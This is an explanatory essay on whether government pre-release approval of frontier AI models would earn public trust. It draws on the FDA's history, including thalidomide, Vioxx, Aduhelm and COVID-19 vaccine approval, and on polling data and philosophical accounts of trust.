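# Would Official Safety Approval of AI Models Earn Public Trust?

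## What is an official approval, and what would it mean for the public to trust one?

Many products can be released to the public only after a government body has reviewed test results and approved their release. In the United States, for example, a company may not market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed its trials. Some politicians, researchers and campaigners want a similar rule for frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) quotes Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor who asked for an FDA-like regime at a congressional hearing in 2023. By May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, was describing a possible order that would require advanced systems to be "proven safe" before release. The White House soon appeared to soften that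 position (Castro, 2026, *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*). In October Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to create modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

Advocates give two reasons for such a rule, safety and public trust. A body with the power to refuse approval might stop a dangerous model. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argues from safety in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposes a standards body whose tests developers would eventually have to pass, and he makes no promise about public trust. Other advocates do appeal to trust. In September 2026, Vinh Nguyen, formerly chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future* that voluntary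 commitments by AI companies are only a start, and that a body with legal authority to enforce standards would help to restore legitimacy. That month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote to the Senate that leading AI companies had "broken the public trust time and again", and asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026).

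The claim is that official approval would make the public trust AI models, but even its supporters attach conditions. Nguyen expects the public to see evaluators as illegitimate if they lack independent funding and guaranteed access to the models. Mike Sexton of Third Way, a Washington think tank that supports mandatory vetting, says that clearance has value only if someone has judged the model safe on the evidence. In *Check Before Launch* (2026), Sexton warns that arbitrary decisions would undermine trust. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation also fears arbitrary decisions, but he opposes approval because he believes a permission requirement turns technical judgements into political ones. Sexton replies, in effect, that the White House already decides case by case and that a law would restrain it.

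### What the authority vouches for

Approval regulation bars a firm from selling or releasing a product until an authority has reviewed test evidence and approved the product. Carpenter and Ezell define it more exactly as a process in which the regulator requires the firm to run tests and uses the data to decide whether the firm may take the next step. A rule that makes developers report their results but gives nobody the power to block a release is a disclosure rule, as was the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked.

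Testing and the regulator's power to veto a launch strengthen each other. Firms follow the regulator's instructions on how to test because they cannot launch without an acceptable result. The regulator probably sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would, so the firm tests more. A firm with other products in development also has reason to behave well, because the same officials will judge those products later. On this account, most of the cost comes from the experiments and very little from the decision itself.

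In everyday speech "approved" covers several arrangements, and officials vouch for something different in each.

- Full approval: after tests for basic toxicity and then trials in patients, a drug regulator vouches that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use. Drug reviewers do not vouch that a medicine is harmless, so "proven safe" is a stricter phrase than the FDA comparison supports.
- Emergency use authorization (EUA): this is a faster US clearance for medical products in a public health emergency, and it rests on less evidence. The FDA vouches that the product may work and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
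- Clearance by similarity: the maker of a medium-risk medical device usually files a notice called a 510(k). The FDA vouches that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, often without new trials in patients.
- Exposure limit plus site permit: for phone masts, one body sets a ceiling on radio-frequency exposure and vouches that levels below it cause no established harm. Local officials then decide whether a mast may stand on a given site, and they vouch only that it meets planning rules.
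- Registration: a firm enters its name or product on an official list. The authority vouches that the entry exists and says nothing about safety.
- Private certification: an auditor outside government vouches that a product or company meets a standard. If the state licenses the auditor, it vouches for the auditor's fitness to check, and not for the product.

Regulators often use several kinds of review and choose among them by risk. American rules exempt most of the lowest-risk medical devices from review before sale, require a notice for most medium-risk devices, and demand full approval for most of the highest-risk ones. The US telecommunications agency NTIA suggested in *Food and Drug Regulation* (2024) that notices might suit limited-risk AI systems, though they could slow development. A law that promised "FDA-style" review of AI could therefore require either extensive trial data or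 just a short comparison with an earlier model, and the public would have much more reason to trust an approval based on trial data.

### Trust, trustworthiness, deference and legitimacy

Trust is the willingness to rely on a person, body or product whose performance one cannot check. A parent who leaves a child with a new babysitter trusts the sitter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trusting someone means accepting that they could let you down while counting on them to be able and willing to do the job. Many philosophers use the word more narrowly than pollsters do. They would say that we rely on an alarm clock without trusting it, because a broken clock can disappoint us but cannot betray us.

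We trust a particular person to do a particular thing, and that trust may not extend to anything else. Someone might trust an agency to catch a model that could help build a biological weapon, and still distrust the company that made the model or the medical advice it gives. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy predict that people would distrust a regulator whose tests covered the dangers that worry AI developers and intelligence officials but ignored ordinary worries about jobs, privacy and inequality.

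Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving reliance, whether or not people give it. A mechanic who repairs brakes properly is trustworthy even if drivers avoid him because another garage cheated them. Outsiders often cannot see what a regulator's trustworthiness depends on. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies after launch. Five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments (31%), which few patients who took the drugs are likely to have known.

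Deference means acting on an authority's verdict without examining the evidence oneself. A diner who enters a restaurant because of the good hygiene rating on its door, without asking to inspect the kitchen, defers to the inspector. Nobody could live without deferring, because, as *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, ordinary planning takes more information than one person can gather and verify. But deference does not always express trust. A patient may take the only drug available while doubting everyone involved with it.

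A body has legitimacy when people accept its right to decide, even if they dislike a particular decision. Footballers who line up for a penalty they think unjust accept the referee's legitimacy, though they may also think this referee incompetent. Similarly, developers and citizens could obey an AI regulator's rulings while having little faith in its tests.

Official approval still requires trust, but it moves much of that trust from the company to the regulator. To the extent that people rely on officials to check AI developers' claims, they must trust the officials' findings. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) made the general point in her BBC Reith lecture *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*. She asked whether the auditors, examiners and police whose job is to prevent abuses of trust were themselves trustworthy, and concluded that every such safeguard must in the end rest on trust in somebody.

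### Why more trust is not always better

O'Neill's later lecture on audit, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, is directly relevant to the claim about AI because it rejects the common view that auditors exist to increase trust. She argues that trust benefits the people who give it only if the recipient deserves it, and that misplaced trust mainly benefits people who deceive others. An audit that encourages trust in the untrustworthy is therefore not worth having. As an example of misplaced trust, she cites the investors, many of them professionals, who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She also gives an example of misplaced distrust, in which some British and German parents refused the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than the disease, and so exposed their own and other people's children to measles.

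How much the public should trust an approval depends on how well the regulator tests models. Suppose that 10 of every 100 models submitted have a dangerous flaw, and that the regulator never rejects a sound one. If it approves every model, 10% of approved models are dangerous, the same share as among those submitted, so approval gives the public no information. If its testers catch two of the ten flawed models, it approves 90 sound models and 8 flawed ones, and the dangerous share falls only to about 8%. If they catch eight, the share falls to about 2%. The certificate would look the same in every case. A campaign that persuaded people to trust weak testers as much as strong ones would raise trust in the polls but leave the public worse informed.

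Ordinary people cannot observe how many flaws the testers catch. O'Neill accepts this, and adds that trustworthiness is much harder to research than trust because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. She proposes that people use indirect evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motive, like the evidence a shopper who knows nothing about computers gets from a specification, a brand and a guarantee. Systems of accountability, including audit, should therefore give institutions a reason to perform well and give non-experts evidence they can use. A regulator could give institutions that reason and still publish reports that no outsider can follow.

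O'Neill also notes that over two or three decades in which British institutions were audited more and more, polls generally showed declining trust in them. This is weak evidence that audit reduced trust, since much else changed in those years, and she doubted in 2002 that people had really become less trusting. But it does count against assuming that closer checking automatically brings trust.

Trust based on good evidence can still be misplaced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who is in fact trustworthy. If a regulator with a fine record cleared a dangerous product, people who believed it the week before would have had justified trust but not well-grounded trust. O'Neill's standard requires the public to respond to evidence, but that evidence may be incomplete.

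### Three things that researchers measure

Studies of official approval measure stated trust, behaviour and organised opposition. Readers who take one of them for another can easily go astray.

Stated trust is the trust people report in polls. In a 2007 British poll by Ipsos MORI, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Such answers are easy to collect, but they leave out distinctions people make. O'Neill observes that a person may trust the family doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack, yet has to give the pollster a single answer.

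Trust can be judged by behaviour, such as whether people take a vaccine or buy a product. O'Neill thinks that when people have a real choice, their behaviour is a better guide than what they say. Britons who told pollsters that they mistrusted companies and professionals still drank tap water and asked for operations, although bottled water and alternative remedies were on sale. Where people have no choice, she argues, their behaviour is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. Vaccination can also mislead, since one worker may take the vaccine because an employer demands it, while another who has full confidence in the regulator never gets round to it.

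Organised opposition consists of petitions, lawsuits, protests and campaigns to block a project. It depends on a committed minority with leaders, money and a target, so it can grow while average trust stays the same. Opponents may also care more about whether a decision was legitimate than whether the project is safe. A resident who uses a phone all day may still campaign against a phone mast beside a school because nobody consulted the parents.

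For frontier AI, behaviour could differ widely from the other two. The person who takes a drug bears most of its risk and can decline it, but a cyberattack carried out with an AI model could harm people who have never used one. Avoiding chatbots does not protect anyone from such an attack, so heavy use of them would be weak evidence that the public accepts the risk. Opponents can object in other ways, such as protest. In July 2026, demonstrators in San Francisco marched past the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind under a banner that read "Stop the AI race".

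Many researchers measure the effect of an approval with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. A respondent might see two AI models side by side, each with a maker, a price, an accuracy score and a line on who tested it, and pick one. Because the features are random, models with government approval are, on average, no cheaper or more accurate than models without it, so any systematic difference in how often people choose them must come from the approval. Suppose respondents pick 56% of the models with government approval and 44% of those that only the maker has tested. The effect of approval is then 12 percentage points, averaged over all the makers, prices and scores in the survey. This does not mean that 12% more people would use an approved model, because respondents had to pick one of the two and may have wanted neither. The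 size of the effect also depends on the comparison. Government approval will have a larger effect when compared with no testing than with testing by a respected private laboratory. If approval attracted one group and repelled another, the average effect could be near zero, and researchers would find the difference only by looking at the groups separately. Because the choices are hypothetical, the results are also closer to stated trust than to behaviour.

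## Why do people take approved drugs without checking the evidence?

KFF's *Americans Value the Health Benefits of Prescription Drugs* (2005) reports a poll in which half of 1,201 American adults said they took a prescription drug every day. Very few of them can have read the trial reports, which run to thousands of pages and take training in statistics to judge. Patients mostly rely on a doctor, and the doctor relies on the FDA to assess what nobody could test in a clinic.

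A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States goes through these steps:

1. It tests the compound in the laboratory and in animals, then files a plan for human trials. The FDA has 30 days to stop the trials before they begin.
2. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose.
3. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for early signs that it works.
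4. In phase 3, several hundred to several thousand patients take either the drug or a comparison, often a placebo. Chance decides who gets which, so researchers can credit the drug with any clear difference in outcomes.
5. The company sends the FDA its results. Agency doctors and statisticians reanalyse the data on individual patients, and inspectors may visit the factories. In difficult cases the agency asks a panel of outside advisers to vote, but the vote does not bind it.
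6. The FDA either approves the drug for a stated use, with a label whose wording it has negotiated with the company, or refuses and lists what is missing. It aims to decide within ten months of accepting an ordinary application and within six for an urgent one.
7. After launch the company must report harms that come to its notice. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, including some that the FDA has never reviewed.

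Usually only a few thousand people have taken a drug before it is approved, so trials can miss harms that are rare or slow to appear. In *Communicating uncertainty about benefits and harms of pharmaceutical products*, the Dartmouth physicians Schwartz and Woloshin give the example of Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug. Its makers withdrew it soon after launch because two patients had developed an often fatal brain infection. They brought it back once doctors knew which patients were most at risk, but new cases then appeared among low-risk patients.

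### How the FDA won the power to refuse

In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and the mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required the company to test it for safety. Javorsky describes in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* how the scandal moved Congress to pass the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act a year later. The act required companies to show the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but if the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could start selling.

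The FDA made its name with a case that began in 1960, when an American firm applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already sold in dozens of countries. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who was in her first month at the agency. She knew that some long-term users had suffered nerve damage, and she thought the company's safety evidence was inadequate. Each time the deadline approached, she asked for more data, which restarted the review period. The company pressed her in dozens of visits, and according to Javorsky, some of her colleagues thought she was unreasonable. In 1961, reports of severe birth defects began to arrive from Europe. Thalidomide injured at least 10,000 children, very few of them American.

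Kelsey had held out for better evidence on a different danger and had not predicted the birth defects, so the episode showed the value of demanding evidence more than the accuracy of any particular forecast. President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962, and that year Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments. Companies now had to prove through well-controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they could not sell it until the FDA had explicitly approved it.

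The new standard also applied to drugs already on sale. With the help of expert panels, the FDA reviewed the products it had cleared between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had judged 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective. For years, then, doctors and patients had relied on more than a thousand ineffective products that the FDA had cleared after checking only their safety.

### Reputation with several audiences

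Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist and co-author of *An FDA for AI?*, gives the fullest account of how these events gave the FDA authority. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of FDA drug regulation, he argues that the agency's power comes only partly from statute. Much of it comes from what particular audiences believe about the agency's abilities and intentions, including drug companies, doctors, scientists, members of Congress, judges, journalists, patients and foreign regulators.

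Carpenter distinguishes four things that an audience may care about in an agency: its performance (whether it does its job competently), its morality (whether it protects people and deals honestly with them), its technical skill, and its respect for legal procedure. An audience can admire the agency on one count and despise it on another. Audiences can also disagree about the same decision. For example, a statistician may support a refusal that a dying patient considers cruel.

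People defer to the FDA because each group finds it difficult or foolish to second-guess a body that others respect. Congress wrote a vague standard in 1962, and the FDA defined what counted as a well-controlled study. The Supreme Court upheld the agency's approach in 1973. Companies design their trials to suit the FDA years before they apply for approval, and foreign governments copied its sequence of trial phases. Doctors learn to think about evidence in terms FDA officials helped define.

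Carpenter also uses reputation to explain the agency's caution. Newspapers name the victims when officials approve a harmful drug, but people who die because a useful drug was delayed seldom know it existed. Approval is also hard to withdraw without admitting a mistake, so an agency that protects its reputation will tend to wait for more data.

Pew Research Center's 2000 survey, *Performance and Purpose; Constituents Rate Government Agencies*, fits this picture of several satisfied audiences. The FDA was rated best of five agencies, and over 80% of each group (medical professionals, regulatory officers in business, health advocates and chronically ill people) viewed it favourably. But most of Carpenter's evidence concerns organised groups that deal with the FDA regularly. Someone who fills a prescription may know almost nothing about the agency's history, and may be relying on a mistaken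 idea of what it does.

### What people think approval means

In a randomised trial published in 2011, Schwartz and Woloshin found that 39% of a national sample of 2,944 American adults believed the FDA approved only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed it approved only drugs without serious side effects. Both beliefs are false. The FDA can approve a drug with a modest benefit, and it approves chemotherapy drugs despite their severe side effects.

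The researchers then asked participants to choose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown to reduce heart attacks and one shown only to lower cholesterol, and between two heartburn drugs, one new and one that had been on the market for eight years. Some participants first read a short explanation of why lower cholesterol is weaker evidence of a drug's benefit than fewer heart attacks, and why new drugs carry more uncertainty. Of those who read it, 71% chose the drug shown to reduce heart attacks, compared with 59% of those who didn't. For heartburn, 53% chose the older drug, compared with 34%.

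Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public* (2011) relays the study's conclusion that neutral explanations worked as well as those telling people what to ask for. The choices were hypothetical, and people in pain with a doctor in front of them might choose differently. Still, a few sentences of explanation changed many people's responses to a drug's approval. In American Medical News (2011), Woloshin and Schwartz asked for such explanations to appear prominently on drug labels and in advertisements.

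An older survey of 329 adults in Sacramento County, California, supports this. Robert Bell, Richard Kravitz and Michael Wilkes reported in a 1999 article on drug advertising that about 43% wrongly thought companies could advertise only "completely safe" drugs, and half wrongly thought the government checked the advertisements in advance.

Doctors make similar mistakes. In a survey of almost 700 American physicians that Aaron Kesselheim, Woloshin and colleagues published in 2016, 73% wrongly believed that an approved drug must be about as effective as other approved drugs. The law requires only that a drug have the effect claimed for it and that its benefits outweigh its risks, and a company can often show this by comparing the drug with a placebo. Javorsky makes the same error when she argues for an AI agency modeled on the FDA and writes that new drugs must be at least as good as current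 treatment. So some of the deference that advocates want to transfer to AI comes from belief in a standard that the FDA does not apply.

Confusion is at most part of the reason people defer. Most of Schwartz and Woloshin's respondents did not hold either false belief. Someone who understood exactly what approval means would still have good reason to take the drug a doctor recommends, since the alternative is to rely on the manufacturer.

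### When the complaint was delay

In the late 1980s the FDA's fiercest critics wanted it to approve drugs sooner. AIDS was killing most of the people who developed it, and the first treatment, AZT, reached the market only in March 1987. That month activists in New York founded ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power. On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 175 of them. People who expected to die within two years disagreed with the agency about how much risk was acceptable. Because the public could see who they were, the victims of delay became as visible as the victims of a bad approval.

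Besides protesting, some activists taught themselves virology and trial design, met officials and eventually sat on research committees. Their allies included drug companies and the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation. Later in October 1988 the FDA issued rules for speeding up work on drugs for life-threatening illnesses, and it then backed a "parallel track" that gave experimental drugs to patients who could not join a trial. In 1992 it created accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease because the drug changes a laboratory measure likely to predict benefit, such as a count of immune cells. The company must confirm the benefit afterwards.

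The activists accepted the FDA's right to decide but fought over how it used that right. By 1994 some worried that they had gone too far. The Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, infuriated other activists by urging the agency not to rush saquinavir, a new type of HIV drug, to market before a larger trial had shown whether it helped.

People who are not desperate tend to prefer caution. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), which campaigns for stronger evidence, cites a POLITICO poll from March 2026 in which Americans preferred stricter testing of new drugs to faster access. A single approval standard has to serve both desperate people and everyone else, and the pressure on officials depends on which group is organised.

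### Opioids, Vioxx and Aduhelm

If reputation produces deference, a serious failure should reduce both. Three well-known failures had very different effects.

The FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller, in December 1995. It allowed Purdue Pharma, the manufacturer, to state on the label that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of the drug, though Purdue had not tested this in a trial. Purdue's sales staff used the claim to reassure doctors. According to the US Government Accountability Office, annual OxyContin prescriptions for pain unrelated to cancer rose from about 670,000 in 1997 to 6.2 million in 2002. The FDA removed the sentence in 2001 and added its strongest type of warning, but total opioid prescribing in the United States kept rising until 2012.

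Trust in the agency seems to have suffered little. Gaffney (2013), in *Public Warms to FDA in Recent Gallup Poll*, reported that 45% of Americans rated its work excellent or good, ahead of many other well-known institutions. A general question like this could easily miss anger about one class of drugs. Even so, the official label had made an untested claim more credible, and the correction did not undo the prescribing habits that had followed.

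Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999, did more damage to the agency's standing, though not immediately. In a trial published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on an older painkiller. The label carried no warning about this until 2002. About 20 million Americans had taken the drug by September 2004, when its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it after a second trial found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes as with a placebo.

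Early polls suggested that the withdrawal had not much worried the public. Ipsos' *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* reported that 85% of adults were confident in the safety of prescription drugs and 77% in the FDA's ability to ensure it. KFF also found 77% confident in the FDA in February 2005, though 27% said their confidence had fallen in recent years and only 8% said it had risen. But about two-thirds of FDA scientists were less than fully confident in the agency's monitoring of drugs already on sale, according to BioSpace's *Survey Shows Lack Of Confidence At FDA*. Government inspectors had surveyed the scientists before the withdrawal, though the public saw the full results only after an advocacy group filed a request for them.

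The polling firm Harris Interactive found a larger change when it asked people to grade the FDA. The share who thought it did a good job on the safety and effectiveness of new drugs fell from 56% in 2004 to 45% in 2007 and 35% in 2008, according to Drug Store News' *Survey shows lack of consumer confidence in FDA* (2008). The decline was uneven, since MM+M (2006) had put the figure at 36% two years earlier. Vioxx was not the only cause, because the FDA was also in a political fight for part of this period over selling the morning-after pill without a prescription, and in 2008 contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, arrived from China. HealthDay's *U.S. Public Lacks Confidence in FDA* (2009) found a partial recovery by April 2009.

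Patients kept taking medicines after the painkiller Vioxx was withdrawn. Americans filled more prescriptions overall in 2008 than in 2004, partly because a new Medicare drug benefit made them cheaper. Sales of Celebrex, a similar painkiller that stayed on the market, roughly halved in 2005, but by then a trial had linked high doses of Celebrex to heart attacks. Congress responded in 2007 by letting the FDA order safety studies and label changes after approval, powers it had largely lacked when the first warnings about Vioxx appeared.

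Public deference to the FDA failed with Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because they looked hopeless, then reanalysed the data and argued that one had succeeded. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, on the ground that it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. It used accelerated approval, a route that AIDS activism had helped to create. Three advisers resigned in response to the approval.

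Biogen priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year. The Cleveland Clinic and Mount Sinai in New York declined to give the drug, and Biogen sold only about $3 million worth in 2021. In 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. Experts brought together by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, to discuss an "FDA for AI" described this kind of resistance from doctors and insurers as a second line of defence, but said comparable checks on AI are still immature.

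It is hard to find an effect of Aduhelm on general trust because the FDA was also deciding on COVID-19 vaccines at the time. Insurers' later decisions are more informative. In 2023 the FDA gave full approval to a related drug, Leqembi, after a trial of about 1,800 patients showed slower decline, and Medicare agreed to cover it. Insurers still accepted the FDA's judgment, but they had learned to ask what kind of approval it had given, which a patient who sees the word "approved" would be unlikely to do.

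### Trust in the FDA since the 1990s

Pollsters have asked different questions about the FDA, so comparisons are safest within one series. In 2010 the Pew Research Center found that favourable views of the agency had dropped by 17 points since 1997–98. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans rating the agency excellent or good fell from 45% in 2013 to 36% (Gallup, 2022). Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025) reports that the agency's rating fell seven points in a year to a record low of between 25% and 31%.

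Since 2023, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have asked people whether they are confident that the FDA provides trustworthy information about public health. The share who were confident fell from 73% in September 2024 to 59% in August 2026, and the share who were "very confident" fell from 23% to 11% (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026).

Party explains much of the movement. KFF asked about trust in the FDA for vaccine information in 2023 and 2025, as WYDaily (2025) reported, and KFF (2026) asked about health information more broadly:

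| When | Trust the FDA for | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | vaccine information | 61% | 86% | 42% |
| Spring 2025 | vaccine information | 57% | 67% | 52% |
| Mid-2026 | health information | 51% | 52% | 56% |

The last row isn't fully comparable because the question changed, but other polls also show Democrats losing confidence after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025 and put Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, in charge of the health department. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) calculated that Republicans' increase in confidence in the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was a quarter of the Democrats' loss. Gallup found similar partisan shifts in agency ratings after earlier changes of president. The legal standard for approving a drug did not change with the presidency, so many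 of these answers must reflect who runs the agency more than how it evaluates medicines.

Suspicion that politics influences the FDA is not new and has not always followed party lines. HispanicAd's *The FDA's reputation with the General Public is under assault* (2006) reported a Harris poll in which 82% of adults thought politics rather than medical science influenced the agency's decisions. Among Republicans, whose party held the White House, the figure was 77%. In April 2026 KFF found that only 36% of adults had at least some confidence in the FDA to act without interference from outside interests, with little difference between the parties.

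In December 2025, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, responded to questions about the agency's falling ratings by citing a study that showed declining trust in doctors and hospitals. Most of that decline happened during the pandemic. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Comparison of Confidence in Custodians of Public Health* (2026) found that trust in doctors was fairly flat from 2023 on, in both its own data and the study's. In August 2026, 87% of Americans were confident in their own doctor or other main health provider, almost the same as two years earlier.

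People also trust some officials within the agencies more than others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026) found that 67% were confident in career scientists at the federal health agencies and 43% in the agencies' leaders. In the same poll, 42% said they would follow the American Academy of Pediatrics and 11% the CDC if the two disagreed about vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B, as they had since that winter. That dispute was about advice rather than a drug approval, but it suggests how much an official verdict depends on doctors being willing to repeat it.

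## Did approval of the COVID-19 vaccines change minds?

Americans began taking COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020 under emergency use authorization. In August 2021 the FDA gave one of them full approval, a stronger clearance for the same product, while tens of millions of people were still declining it. Polls had suggested that full approval would persuade many of them. In June, KFF (2021) had asked unvaccinated adults whether full approval of one of the vaccines would make them more likely to get a dose, and 31% said yes, as did nearly half of those who planned to "wait and see" how the vaccines worked for others. The chance to win a million dollars in a lottery appealed to only 23%.

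Because most adults didn't know the vaccines' status, KFF suspected that people were expressing a general worry about safety. Just 32% knew that the FDA had authorized the vaccines only for emergency use, while 21% thought it had already fully approved them and 45% were unsure. Still, 32% of the unvaccinated people who knew the status said that approval would make them more likely to get a dose, almost the same share as among the rest.

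In the same poll, 53% of the unvaccinated said the vaccines' newness was a major reason they had not been vaccinated, and full approval might have reassured them. But 38% said they did not trust the government, so approval by the FDA, a government agency, may have been less likely to persuade them.

### What people did after 23 August 2021

The FDA approved Pfizer's vaccine for people aged 16 and over on 23 August. Bailey and Wilson (2022), in *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval*, compared the doses given afterwards with a forecast of the doses that would have been given without approval. They used daily US vaccination counts from 25 July onwards and daily counts from the United Kingdom, where the FDA's decision had no direct force. They fitted a statistical model to the counts from both countries before approval and used it to project the US counts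 forward. They ended the comparison just before 9 September, when President Biden announced vaccine mandates, so that they would not mistake an effect of the mandates for an effect of approval. That left about two and a half weeks of data after approval.

| Doses after approval | Given | Forecast without approval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doses | 6.2 million | 7.4 million | 16% fewer |
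| Doses completing a course | 6.1 million | 3.4 million | 77% more |
| All doses | 13.2 million | 9.8 million | 36% more |

At face value, approval discouraged unvaccinated people from getting a first dose and brought back people who had already had one. Bailey and Wilson suggested that some of the unvaccinated distrusted official sources, or had put off taking another company's vaccine while they reconsidered. They thought that approval might have prompted people who had missed or dreaded their second appointment to get the second dose. Bailey, the lead author, said that approval "seems to change some people's behavior", according to USA Today's *Some hoped FDA approval of Pfizer's COVID vaccine would convince unvaccinated Americans* (2022).

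The rise in second doses probably had much more to do with the dosing schedule than with approval. The schedule put Pfizer's two doses three weeks apart and Moderna's four weeks apart, so anyone who followed it and had a second dose between 23 August and 8 September had taken the first between 26 July and 18 August, before the FDA acted. First doses had been climbing in those weeks as the Delta variant spread. The forecast also suggests a backlog, because it has people starting vaccination at more than twice the rate at which others finish it. Most people who start return for the second dose, so second doses were going to rise with or without approval.

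The estimated fall in first doses is also uncertain. The model's trend was fitted to a month when fear of Delta was driving people to clinics. If the most frightened had already gone by late August, first doses would have levelled off anyway, and the model would have attributed the shortfall to approval. The British series could not correct for this well, since nearly nine in ten Britons aged 16 and over had already had a first dose. When Bailey and Wilson left the British figures out, the estimated rise in all doses dropped from 36% to 20%. Two and a half weeks is also a short time for a hesitant person to reconsider, talk to a doctor and book an appointment.

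A federal analysis made a simpler comparison between two vaccines in the same country. Between 23 August and 3 September, daily doses of Pfizer's vaccine rose by 16%, from 575,000 to 668,000, while doses of Moderna's, which still had only emergency authorization, rose by 5%. Both then declined, according to Cohen's CNN report, *Full FDA approval of Pfizer’s Covid-19 vaccine had only a modest impact*. Delta and the general news affected both vaccines, so the gap is better evidence for an effect of approval than the rise in second doses. It is still imperfect, because Pfizer's was the only vaccine that Americans aged 12 to 17 could have, and schools were reopening.

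### What people said about their reasons

Surveys taken in the weeks after approval suggest a small effect. *COVID-19 Vaccine Uptake and Intentions Following US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (Scherer, Parker and Gidengil, 2022) reports an online survey of Americans conducted between 24 August and 9 September. Bloomberg Law's *Full Pfizer Shot Approval Failed to Move Needle on Vaccinations* (2022) gives the sample size as 535 adults. Nineteen had taken a first dose since approval, 45 meant to do so as soon as possible, 244 were hesitant, and 224 would refuse or would accept only under a mandate. The researchers had no earlier answers from the same people, so they could not measure how many had changed their minds, but most of the unvaccinated respondents remained unpersuaded.

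Scherer and his co-authors, quoted in Drug Topics' *COVID-19 Vaccine*, suggested that people who had said they were waiting for approval may have given that answer because it sounded respectable, or may have "moved the goal post" once approval arrived.

Gallup's *More in U.S. Vaccinated After Delta Surge, FDA Decision* (2021) gives some reason to doubt both. In mid-August, 5% of American adults said they did not plan to be vaccinated mainly because they were waiting for full approval or proof of safety, and a month later 1% did. If these people had just found new excuses, other reasons for refusing should have become more common, but none on Gallup's list grew by more than a point. The total share who refused fell from 23% to 20%, and the share who had been vaccinated rose from 69% to 75%. So approval may have helped persuade a few percent of adults, but it could not have persuaded many more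 in this way, because so few had been waiting for it.

Approval may not deserve even that much credit. The share of Americans worried about catching the virus had risen from 17% in June to 40% by September. When KFF (2021) asked people vaccinated since the start of June for their reasons, 39% named rising Delta cases as a major reason and 38% named reports of hospitals filling up. Only 15% named full approval as a major reason, and 2% as the main one. Some of these people had taken their first dose before the 23 August approval, which would lower the figures for approval, but not by enough to explain the gap.

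### Approval as permission for mandates

Before the decision, KFF's president, Drew Altman, argued in the column *How Full FDA Approval Could Spur Vaccination* that the largest benefit of approval might come from emboldening employers and local governments to require vaccination. Some hospitals that already required it had met resistance from staff, and approval would give them justification.

Within hours of the FDA's announcement, the Pentagon ordered all active-duty personnel to be vaccinated, Fortune (2021) reported. American law had allowed service members to refuse a product under emergency authorization unless the president waived that right, so the FDA's decision removed both a legal and a political obstacle to the order. Between August and September, the share of workers who told Gallup that their employer would require vaccination rose from 19% to 29%.

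Approval can raise uptake through mandates without changing anyone's opinion, but only up to a point. KFF found that 34% of unvaccinated workers would be likely to get vaccinated if their employer required it, but only 12% said they would if they could choose weekly testing instead.

### Experiments on emergency and full approval

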